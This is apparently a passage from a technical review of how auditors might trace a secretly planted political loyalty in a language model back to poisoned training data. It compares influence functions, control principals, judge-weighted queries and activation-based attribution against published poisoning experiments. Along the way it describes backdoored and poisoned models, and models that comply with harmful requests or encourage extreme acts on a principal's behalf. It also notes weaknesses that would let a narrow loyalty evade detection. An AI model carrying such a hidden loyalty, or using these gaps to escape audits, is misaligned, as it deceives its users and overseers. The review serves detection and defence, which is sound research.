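As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attribution study of these models or of any other secretly loyal model. A second possible testbed is *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with 14 hidden behaviors, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Its 14-billion-parameter versions are openly available. Until someone publishes such a study, the case for any particular query rests on tests with other behaviors and on how the attribution calculation works.

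### One disloyal response

For a query made from one disloyal response, f is the log-probability of that response given the prompt. This is a sum over the tokens in the response, so its gradient adds up a contribution from every token. Only some of those contributions relate to the loyalty. Others come from ordinary English grammar, the style of an assistant giving advice, the politician's name, and the parties and rivals that usually appear near that name.

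A training document gets a high score if it made enough of these tokens more likely, whichever ones they were. News reports, speeches and encyclopedia entries about the politician all do this, and there may be thousands of them for each poisoned conversation. The query measures how the model came to write this text, but the investigator wants to know why it took the politician's side. Kowal and colleagues similarly say that single-example queries favor matching wording over matching meaning, and that one response can't represent the many forms a behavior may take.

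*Under the Influence* shows how large this effect can be for simple facts. Its queries were statements linking two names, such as a capital and its country, and its models were trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Cosine similarity also gives a name more weight in a very short text, so fragments such as a newspaper dateline ranked high. A loyalty also links two things, a politician and a willingness to encourage extreme acts, so a naive search for it would probably return many documents about the politician alone.

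### Subtracting a control principal

A control principal is a figure comparable to the suspected principal, but one the model is not suspected of serving. Lamerton and Roger used four to check whom their 7-billion-parameter model served. When auditors knew everything, the fixed techniques revealed loyalty to the real principal in 18% of 50 attempts and apparent loyalty to each control in 4 to 8%. An auditor who tested only one of the controls might have mistaken the apparent loyalty for a real one.

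The same comparison works for attribution. The investigator replaces the politician's name in the prompt and response with the control's name and runs the search again. If the first ranking is full of news about the politician and the second of news about the control, the query returns news coverage for any politician, and the first ranking is not evidence of a loyalty. If the first ranking also contains a batch of conversations with would-be extremists, but the second contains nothing similar, those conversations need an explanation.

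An investigator can also subtract one set of scores from the other. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested this on a model that summarizes news. They had replaced certain names in its training summaries, for example London with Belfast in 1,234 of them (0.6% of the data). They then corrected five of the model's summaries that had the wrong name, and ranked the training examples by how much they favored the wrong versions over the corrected ones.

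For London and Belfast, the area under the precision-recall curve was 96% with the subtraction and 18% without it. This area measures how well a ranking keeps guilty examples above innocent ones as an investigator reads further down, and a random order scores about 0.6%. The AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.927 without the subtraction. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen guilty example scores above a randomly chosen innocent one. With over 160 innocent examples for every guilty one, a ranking with an AUC of 0.93 can still place many innocent examples above the guilty ones. Ladhak and colleagues used their own scoring method, but the subtraction doesn't depend on it. Adding the subtraction and a trained classifier to TracIn raised its result from 2% to 87%.

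This success may not carry over to loyalties. In the news test, the wrong name was itself the error, so swapping the name isolated the error, but swapping a politician's name in a disloyal response changes both the loyalty and the name. The subtraction cancels what the two responses share, such as the grammar and the encouragement of violence, but leaves everything specific to the politician, including the news coverage. *Under the Influence* reports the same problem with ordinary keyword search, where subtracting the wrong answer to a factual question left little more than a search for the right answer's name. Putting the politician's name in the prompt and keeping it out of the response helps, since only the response's tokens count toward f. The name would still affect the gradient, because the model reads the prompt before it writes the response.

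The choice of control also matters, and using several is safer than using one. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without refusals sometimes acted disloyally on behalf of other politicians, mostly those who resembled the principal. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician and 0 of 11 about another. If an investigator chose the first politician as the control, the subtraction would also remove part of the loyalty. A very different politician would avoid this but share less vocabulary and background with the principal, so less of the irrelevant material would cancel.

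The same model encouraged extreme acts *against* the principal in 39% of conversations where the user wanted it to. Prompts in which the politician stands to lose are therefore another useful control, because without them an investigator could mistake a general willingness to discuss violence involving the politician for loyalty.

### Weighting many responses by a judge's score

Paulo and colleagues made a stronger kind of query for the broad misbehavior they studied. They put 44 questions to a misaligned model, sampled ten answers to each, and had another language model score every answer. They subtracted the average score for the question from each answer's score and used the difference as that answer's weight. In essence, the query is

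f(θ) = Σ (s − s̄) log p(answer | question)

where s is the answer's score, s̄ is the average for that question, and the sum runs over all the answers.

Suppose one of ten answers to a question scores 9 for disloyalty and the other nine score 0. The average is 0.9, so the disloyal answer gets a weight of 8.1 and each of the others gets −0.9. The weights add up to zero, so any gradient component that all ten answers share cancels out. Paulo and colleagues' examples are writing in English and being able to give advice. In a search for a loyalty, the politician's name would also mostly cancel, because every answer responds to the same prompt about the same politician.

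This query would not separate a loyalty from a general willingness to encourage extreme acts, because that willingness would also raise the score of some answers. To separate them, the investigator can build the same weighted query for a control principal and subtract it. To show what each step removes, we can use an invented example in which a document can change a model in three independent ways: by making text about the politician more likely, by making the model more willing to encourage extremism for anyone's benefit, and by making it more willing to do so for this politician in particular. An encyclopedia entry has effects of 4, 0 and 0; a violent manifesto has effects of 0, 3 and 0; and a poisoned conversation has effects of 1, 1 and 2. Each score is the sum of a document's effects after each is multiplied by the query's weight for it.

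| Query | Weights: name, extremism, loyalty | Encyclopedia entry | Violent manifesto | Poisoned conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disloyal response | 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| The same, minus a control principal | 3, 0, 1 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| Judge-weighted responses | 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge-weighted, minus a control principal | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last query ranks the poisoned conversation first. In a real model these effects overlap, so they would not cancel completely. The poisoned conversation's own score also falls from 7 to 2, while the noise from random projection and other approximations may not shrink with it. So even a query that isolates the loyalty perfectly in theory may leave a signal too weak to detect.

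The last query might also find the harmless-looking refusals in Lamerton and Roger's training set. Training on a refusal to encourage extreme acts for the control principal makes the model less willing to act for that principal, and subtracting this negative effect gives a positive score. Ordinary safety training about the control principal would score higher for the same reason, so an investigator would still have to check where the refusals came from.

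The judge's mistakes directly affect the weights. When Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of their judge's decisions by hand, they agreed with 45, and all five errors were false alarms. Three of the five came from the ten conversations in which the judge had reported disloyalty on behalf of a different politician. False alarms of this kind would strengthen the control query and so subtract some of the real signal.

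An investigator may not need to cover every situation in which the behavior appears. Paulo and colleagues got similar results when they built the query from only half of their questions. But their models misbehaved across many subjects, and a partial query may work less well for a narrow loyalty. Results from supervised fine-tuning also don't establish how well attribution works after reinforcement learning, where *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes it as largely untested.

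The method's biggest limitation is that the model has to misbehave at least sometimes. If all ten answers to a question get the same score, every weight is zero and the question adds nothing to the query. If each answer has a 3% chance of being disloyal, only about 26% of questions would produce at least one disloyal answer in ten.

### When there is a suspicion but no example

An auditor who can't get the model to act disloyally can write the disloyal response instead. As Anthropic explains, influence functions can start from the probability that the model assigns to a given response, and a model assigns some probability to any text, including text it would never produce. But the gradient may mostly reflect how the auditor's writing differs from the model's usual style. To guard against this, the auditor can write a proper answer to the same prompt in the same style and subtract its log-probability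 from that of the disloyal answer. This works like a judge-weighted query with weights of +1 and −1, except that it doesn't require the model to misbehave. The auditor can then repeat the pair for control principals.

To write a query, the auditor still has to guess the principal and the situation. Lamerton and Roger consider searching every combination of the two by behavioral testing, but they conclude that this would take too many automated audits, perhaps 20 per combination. With 25 names and ten situations, the total would be 5,000 audits. Written queries would need only a few gradients per combination, and a method that stores the training gradients could reuse them for every query. But some of the 250 resulting rankings will look suspicious by chance. To measure how often this happens, the auditor could run the same ten situations with politicians they have no reason to suspect.

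An auditor can also test the suspicion before running attribution, without knowing what activates the suspected behavior. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, changing only a small share of the parameters. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. In tests on five pairs of models, ten kinds of prompting attack did not distinguish the model with a hidden behavior from its clean counterpart, but training 5% of the parameters separated all five pairs.

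The share of parameters trained matters because training too few teaches the model nothing and training all of them erases the difference. A clean copy of the model helps but is not essential. Kane and colleagues also compared behaviors within one model, an openly available Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When they trained 5% of its parameters, the model reached 64% of the level that full training produced for this behavior, and 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. For a suspected loyalty, the auditor could compare how easily the model learns to favor different politicians, but nobody has shown that this works. Kane and colleagues tested seven models from *AuditBench*, none of which had a geopolitical loyalty, and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

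If the test is positive, the auditor can use the retrained copy to generate disloyal responses. Some of their content will come from the auditor's own examples, so the auditor should compute the gradients on the original model and treat the responses as written queries.

A model might also describe its own hidden behavior. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a model report what its fine-tuning taught it, and *WaXup* (2026) improves on this approach with the *AuditBench* models, some of which have a geopolitical loyalty. If the model names a principal, the auditor would know which queries to write. Since models also report loyalties they don't have, the auditor should check the report against control principals before relying on it. An auditor who can find a direction inside the model that represents the loyalty could use that direction as the query instead, without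 needing a disloyal response.

Sometimes the auditor has no principal in mind. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. The method first ranks 141 kinds of task by how much the two models' predictions differ. It then samples answers on the top three and looks for words that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's. Among 108 models poisoned to insert chosen content into answers on one kind of task, it identified the right task for 56, including 45 of the 53 that inserted the content in at least 60% of those answers. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. The auditor could use the recurring words and the answers that contain them as a query.

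A narrow loyalty would be harder for this method to find. It may have no recurring phrase, and on ordinary conversations Lamerton and Roger's three main models made almost the same predictions as the originals. So the comparison would have to include conversations with users who want to commit extreme acts on the principal's behalf. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of candidates, their method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

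## Attribution through the model's internal representations

Every query so far has been a piece of text, and the gradient of a text reflects its names, grammar and style as well as the loyalty. Another family of methods avoids much of this by using activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, and passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Many properties of a passage, such as whether it refuses a request, roughly correspond to a direction v in the space of these lists. The dot product of v with the activations measures how strongly the passage has the property.

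The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations on passages that have the property and subtract the average on passages that lack it. An investigator can also train a probe, a small classifier that tells the two sets apart, and use its weights as the direction. Neither method requires the model to misbehave first, because the investigator can write the passages.

### Concept Influence: a direction as the query

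Kowal and colleagues keep the influence function and change only the query. In their method, Concept Influence, f is no longer the probability of a response. It is how far the model's activations a on a test passage x point along v:

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

The influence of a training example z is then

df/dε = −∇(v · a(x, θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

(Their version leaves out the minus sign, which only reverses the ranking.) A positive score means that more weight on z would move the model's activations on x further along v. The passage x still affects the result, but a training example no longer scores higher for making the passage's individual words more likely.

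One of Kowal and colleagues' test prompts shows why this helps. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on violence, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. The researchers grouped the training data by topic and found that, with the ordinary query, the most influential groups were about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they used a direction for "evil" instead, the most influential groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of these groups' influence came from the harmful part of the dataset.

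Concept Influence was also tested by removing training examples from four fine-tuning datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. Removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the models' misbehavior more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. But half of each dataset was bad, so finding the bad examples was far easier than finding the poisoned examples behind a loyalty when they make up only 3% of the data.

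Concept Influence saves no time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, against 1,161 for the ordinary influence function, and neither figure includes computing the Hessian. The savings come from a series of simplifications. Let J be the table that gives how each activation changes with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations, not the parameters. By the chain rule, the influence is

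−vᵀ Jₓ H⁻¹ J_zᵀ g

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged, gives −vᵀ Jₓ J_zᵀ g. Doing the same to the product Jₓ J_zᵀ gives −vᵀg. The list −g is the change in activations that would make the training response more likely. A rough substitute for it is the difference between the activations on the training response and those on the response the model would have written itself:

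score = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

This score, called Projection Difference, comes from Anthropic's earlier research on persona vectors. Leaving out the second term gives Vector Filter, which is v · a(training response). On the same 1,000 examples, Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57 seconds, which is about 20 times faster than Concept Influence.

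Kowal and colleagues call these first-order approximations, but the second replacement removes the product Jₓ J_zᵀ as well as the curvature. This product describes how a parameter change that helps the model learn z also changes its processing of x. Without it, the score measures whether z resembles the concept rather than whether learning z would affect the behavior. Vector Filter also gives high scores to examples that teach the model nothing. If a training response and the model's own response would both score 5 along v, Projection Difference gives 0 and Vector Filter gives 5.

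The shortcuts worked well when the bad training examples resembled the behavior being tested. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, which looks nothing like "evil", but it beat every other method on a real dataset of human-written conversations. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that Vector Filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its harmfulness score was 0.8 rather than 2.3. These shortcuts might therefore find openly disloyal conversations in a poisoned dataset, but they are less likely to find examples that teach the loyalty indirectly.

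### RepT: activations combined with their gradients

After their negative results with influence functions in 2024, the same researchers proposed a replacement. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, describe RepT, which takes a bad response and its prompt as the query but never computes a gradient over the parameters. For every training example and for the query, it builds a signature h from two lists of numbers joined end to end:

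h(z) = [activations at the last token of the prompt, gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response]

The first list summarizes what the model has taken from the prompt just before it answers. The second list describes how the activations would have to change for the model to start the given response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the example's signature and the query's. RepT uses the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, or the last layer if no layer stands out.

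Li and colleagues tested RepT on data poisoned with a trigger. In 250 of 5,000 ordinary instruction examples (5%), they added a short trigger to the prompt and changed the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters on this data, and each model then showed the poisoned behavior on more than 99% of new prompts containing the trigger. For every model, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned. Seven methods that use parameter gradients, including influence functions and TracIn, never exceeded 7.7%, and a random ranking would give 5%.

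Li and colleagues suggest that the parameter-gradient methods failed because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. These methods did better on another task, in which 100 of 1,000 examples contained a planted factual error. Of the ten examples that influence functions ranked highest, 60 to 98% contained the error, depending on the model and the error.

The trigger test suited RepT because the same trigger appeared in every poisoned prompt and every query. An investigator with such a query could have found the poison with a keyword search for the trigger. The loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied has no fixed trigger, only a kind of situation that users can describe in many ways. RepT also uses only the first token of the response, so it could miss a disloyal answer that opens with the same sympathetic phrase as a proper one. Li and colleagues measured how well the ranking matched the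 known labels, which doesn't show whether the behavior disappears after retraining.

RepT is fast when training has updated all of a model's parameters. On a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way, it took 0.43 hours, while LESS, the most accurate of the gradient methods that could run, took 140 hours.

### Preference pairs in OLMo 2

The best test on real training data is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It examines OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data and intermediate versions of the model. One stage of training used direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference training method in which every prompt comes with one accepted and one rejected response.

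After DPO, OLMo 2 showed a behavior that nobody had planted. It had refused harmful requests before DPO, but now it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction. It still refused the same request without one. For example, it wrote false claims about a competitor in 95% of attempts when the user asked for no more than 50 words, and in none when the user set no limit.

To trace it, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. They ran the pre-DPO model over both responses to each prompt, averaged the activations across tokens, and subtracted those for the refusal from those for the compliant response. The average of these differences is the behavior vector, b. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they calculated a similar difference between the accepted and rejected responses:

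score = cos(b, a(accepted) − a(rejected))

Much of what the two responses share, including the topic, cancels out, as in a judge-weighted query. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse pattern.

Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model on edited data. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs (8% of the data) cut the harmful behavior by 63%, and swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. When 30,000 pairs were removed, this ranking worked better than a gradient method or a language model that rated toxicity, but both did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model. The $30 doesn't cover finding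 the 150 prompts. Xiao and Aranguri selected these from 8,000 by sampling 100 responses per prompt from each version of the model, with and without the formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million responses.

The label-swapping result is encouraging for tracing a loyalty taught through false preference labels. Each response in a preference pair might look harmless, but the difference between the accepted and rejected responses would point toward the principal.

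A further experiment suggests that these rankings are less reliable for identifying who is responsible. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri looked for the four whose accepted responses appeared most often near the top of the ranking. Removing every pair that involved these four reduced the behavior by 84%. But when they repeated this with four different ranking methods, each method picked a different set of four models, so if the sources had been employees, the choice of method would have determined who came under suspicion.

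### Finding a behavior that nobody has named

The same vectors can help an investigator who has no behavior in mind. Xiao and Aranguri took random user prompts and, for each one, calculated the difference between the model's responses before and after DPO. They compared every difference with the difference vectors of randomly chosen preference pairs, which gave a grid of similarities with prompts as rows and pairs as columns. When they used a standard clustering method to place similar rows and similar columns next to each other, blocks appeared in the grid.

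One block linked prompts that now drew wordier responses to pairs that rewarded wordiness. Another linked harmful requests that the model had begun to accept to pairs that rewarded compliance. A person who read a few examples from that block could identify the problem without having suspected it. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that the grid alone would have led them to the effect of formatting instructions. A narrow loyalty would be even harder to find this way, because random prompts would rarely trigger it.

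Analyzing the training data alone avoids this problem. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable concept. The method first groups preference pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response was accepted. Within each group, it then measures whether a concept appears more often in the accepted or the rejected responses, compared with the rest of the dataset. For example, the first step could group pairs that praise a politician with pairs that criticize the same politician, and the second step would show whether the labels reward the praise.

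Bhalla and colleagues used this method on about 260,000 preference pairs to predict which concepts would become more or less common in the model's responses after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, as a loyalty would be, a related method accounted for 58%. Each kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

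The method found several changes that few people would think to test for. The model became more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas by a pond and kill the fish. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, notes that the method revealed this behavior before anyone had defined it as something to monitor. The model also began to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, though Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that its overall level of flattery stayed about the same.

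To test the method, the researchers planted a habit of mentioning goblins in 5% of the prompts at two stages of training. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and the method identified the planted habit. However, a loyalty may be less conspicuous than goblins because it may have no recurring word. The method also requires a rejected response for comparison, and ordinary fine-tuning data doesn't include one.

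### Separating favor from knowledge

An investigator tracing a loyalty needs to use a direction that represents favoring the principal as the query. If the investigator subtracts activations on unrelated text from activations on responses that favor a politician, the difference will mostly represent the politician rather than favoring them. The search would then return news coverage of the politician, as it does when the query is a single disloyal response.

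Comparing favorable and proper responses about the same politician removes much of this confusion, but the proper response in Lamerton and Roger's scenario is a refusal, so the difference between the two may mostly represent compliance.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used activation differences to predict how DPO would change the values that OLMo 3 expressed. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes, but most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and they concluded that their method was probably detecting only that. *Where do LLM values come from*, which studies the same model, found that the directions for many different values share a large component, probably related to refusal. A direction labeled "favors this politician" could likewise give a convincing ranking because it detects this shared component rather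 than favoritism toward the politician.

A control principal helps here as well. With P as the suspected principal and Q as the control, the direction becomes

v = [a(favors P) − a(neutral on P)] − [a(favors Q) − a(neutral on Q)]

A general willingness to comply appears in both brackets and cancels, but everything else may cancel too. Suppose the model represents "favors P" as one component for P plus another for favoring whoever the text is about. Each bracket then contains only the second component, and v is zero apart from noise. v is useful for the search only if the model has a distinct representation of favoring P. A loyal model may have acquired one in training that a clean model lacks, so it makes sense to calculate v in both the suspected model and a clean one.

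If v is mostly noise, the investigator can score every training example along two directions, one for P and one for favoring the person under discussion, and read the examples that score high on both. An encyclopedia entry about P should score high only on the first, and propaganda for a rival should score high only on the second. P's own campaign speeches would score high on both, so someone would still have to set them aside by hand.

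### Why similarity does not prove cause

The closest published test of such a direction had poor results. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and tried to trace seven behaviors, including siding with the Chinese Communist Party and leaning liberal. They ranked the training data with probes, activation differences, EK-FAC and a language-model judge, then retrained without the top 10%. For every behavior except refusal, removing the top 10% generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. Most of the behaviors also appeared in models trained only on coding problems.

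Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of these behaviors before fine-tuning, as part of the character of an AI assistant, and that almost any assistant-like data would bring them out. The top-ranked examples resembled the behavior but weren't needed to produce it.

The same methods did better when Rosser and Lee planted the cause themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and training on this mix made the model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

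| How the removed examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

Activation differences found slightly fewer of the bad examples than EK-FAC but reduced the misbehavior much more, so counting the bad examples a method finds can't replace testing it by retraining. The judge did best because reckless financial advice is easy to recognize from the text.

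A planted loyalty should behave more like the second experiment, because the model wouldn't have it without the poison. But similarity could still miss part of the cause. For example, a direction from refusal to compliance would rank refusals near the bottom, even though they kept Lamerton and Roger's loyalty narrow. *STRIDE* (2026) criticizes representation-based methods more broadly for typically scoring similarity without modeling how training data changes a model's predictions.

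A high rank is also weak evidence on its own, since some example must rank first for any behavior, as *Where do LLM values come from* points out. Xiao and Aranguri strengthened their case by adding the behavior vector to the activations of the pre-DPO model. The model then complied with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction. This shows that the vector can produce the behavior, but they had to retrain the model to show that the top-ranked pairs had helped teach it.

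Narrowing down the data with activations before running a gradient method saves computing power, but it could discard examples that the gradient method would have ranked near the top. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models by using one method's scores to predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Between gradient methods and methods based on activations, the predictions were right at most about 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

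Results from deliberately built test models may not carry over to a real attack. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what activation differences reveal about such a model depends on how researchers trained it, how they generated its training data, and which model they compare it with. An attacker could train the model or generate the data differently, and an investigator may not have a clean copy of the model for comparison.

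## How well attribution finds poison that researchers planted

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting poison in the training data, training a model on it, and checking where the method ranks the planted examples. Published results range from nearly complete success to worse than guessing. Some of this variation comes from the methods, and some comes from the attacks the researchers chose and how they measured success.

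### What counts as finding the poison

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged. Both depend on how far down the ranking the investigator reads. AUC summarizes the whole ranking and doesn't depend on a cutoff.

A high AUC can come with poor precision, as in Ladhak and colleagues' news experiment. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) poisoned 125 of 50,000 training images, and EK-FAC ranked the images with an AUC of 0.94. At the cutoff that caught 97% of the poison, precision was 0.9%. About 13,000 images were flagged, over a quarter of the dataset, with roughly a hundred clean images for every poisoned one. Precision is also hard to interpret without the poison fraction. A precision of 6% would be a strong result if 0.1% of the data were poison, but almost worthless if 5% were.

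The linear datamodeling score compares predicted with actual losses after retraining without random groups of examples, so it doesn't depend on which examples are poisoned. This tests what an influence score is supposed to estimate, but a random group contains very little poison. In the 50,000-image dataset, 500 images chosen at random would include one or two poisoned ones. A method could predict nearly all of the retraining results from its scores for clean images and still score the poisoned ones wrongly. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also note that the linear datamodeling score takes hundreds of retraining runs, and they chose measures that need less computation for *DATE-LM*, their set of standard tests for attribution on language models.

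A removal test comes closest to what an investigator wants to know, and it can succeed even when the ranking looks poor. *Δ-Influence* tests an attack called Witches' Brew, which slightly alters correctly labeled images so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the paper's method found only 19% of the 500 poisoned images, with an AUC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing. Yet when the researchers retrained the model without the flagged images, the attack never succeeded. When they removed the other 81% of the poison instead, it succeeded every time. A small part of the poison apparently did all the damage, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the flagged set also included roughly 2,800 clean images and the other set included none.

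An attribution method can easily pass a removal test if it removes enough data. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a cleanup procedure that keeps deleting the top-ranked examples until the misclassification stops. This succeeds by definition, as Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge, so the informative measure is how much clean data the procedure also deletes.

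### Two early successes on classifiers

In 2022, two groups showed that planted poison could be traced with high accuracy, though mostly in systems much simpler than a chatbot.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, started from one misclassified input and searched for groups of training examples that caused the error, rather than individual ones. For each training example, their method computes the change in the network's last layer that would make the model forget the example, meaning assign every class an equal probability. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by the similarity of these changes. Next, it briefly trains the model to forget one cluster and checks whether the model becomes less confident in the misclassification. If not, the cluster didn't cause the error, and the method discards it. The method repeats this process on the remaining examples until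 it can't discard any more clusters.

For a simple trigger attack on CIFAR-10, the loss on the misclassified input started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Ordinary influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for the simple trigger attack, and on the much larger ImageNet dataset they had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

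Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to a group effect. An attack needs a critical mass of poison, so each poisoned example contributes little and its score is hard to tell from noise. They also found that the poison their method missed was mostly harmless. In an attack triggered by eyeglasses, leaving out the missed examples lowered the success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for the same number of random poisoned examples.

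These results came under favorable conditions. The attacks that changed labels poisoned 10% of the training data, and a classifier spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes, which has no obvious equivalent in a long conversation. Jia, Fang and colleagues later applied the idea to finding malicious participants when many parties train a shared model on their own data (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, 2025).

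Hammoudeh and Lowd still scored training examples individually, and studied why those scores fail. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". These models classified every new handwritten zero as an airplane, while models trained without the 150 zeros did no better than chance, so the mislabeled zeros were clearly the cause. Even so, none of the four standard attribution methods reliably ranked handwritten zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs there instead.

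The models had learned the zeros so thoroughly that the zeros' gradients were tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this problem the low-loss penalty. To correct it, they divided every gradient by its length, as cosine similarity does, and added up the results over many checkpoints. In the zeros experiment, the correction raised the area under the precision-recall curve by as much as 25 times.

The same approach worked on text. Hammoudeh and Lowd fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Of about 67,400 training sentences, 50 (0.07%) were poisoned. Given the phrase the attack targeted, their method ranked the poisoned sentences above the rest almost perfectly, while the uncorrected methods did poorly.

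They also addressed the case where an investigator doesn't know which output to trace, which matters for secret loyalties. The target of an attack has an unusual number of very strong influences in the training data, while a normal prediction draws on many weak ones. Their method scores the training data against every output in a batch and picks out the outputs with abnormally many high scores. An investigator could screen a log of suspicious conversations this way, but the log would have to contain a disloyal response. The experiments didn't test how to obtain one, because the targets were already in the batch.

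### Comparing scores before and after a change to the query

*Δ-Influence* also starts from one misclassified image, but it looks at how the scores change when the image and its label change. It computes EK-FAC scores for the image, then applies an alteration such as a blur or rotation and pairs the altered image with a random label. If this change breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, poisoned training examples lose most of their influence, while clean examples show no consistent pattern. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags the examples whose scores drop sharply almost every time.

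The tests used ResNet18, a small image classifier. The BadNet attack adds a small patch to an image, while the frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern across it. Poisoned images made up 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 0.25% for CIFAR-100, except that BadNet needed 0.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | EK-FAC: precision | EK-FAC: recall | EK-FAC: AUC | Δ-Influence: precision | Δ-Influence: recall | Δ-Influence: AUC |
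|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 2.8% | 67.1% | 0.87 | 17.6% | 99.1% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 0.89 | 13.3% | 100% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 0.57 | 3.3% | 19.4% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 3.2% | 70.0% | 0.71 | 37.3% | 96.9% | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 0.94 | 2.9% | 100% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 0.68 | 2.1% | 62.4% | 0.75 |

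Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases. Retraining without the images that EK-FAC flagged did so in three. TRAK's precision never exceeded 1.9%. Most of the flagged images were clean even in the best of these lists, so the method can help repair a model but is a poor basis for accusing anyone of poisoning it.

In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Reversing the meaning of a test sentence should make ordinary training examples that supported the original answer count against it, so their scores should change sign. A fixed trigger works regardless of meaning, so the poisoned examples should keep their strong scores.

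Li fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on 50,000 instructions, including 1,000 poisoned ones that contained a certain name and always had a positive label. With one way of reversing the meaning, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, compared with about 13 expected from a random selection of the same size.

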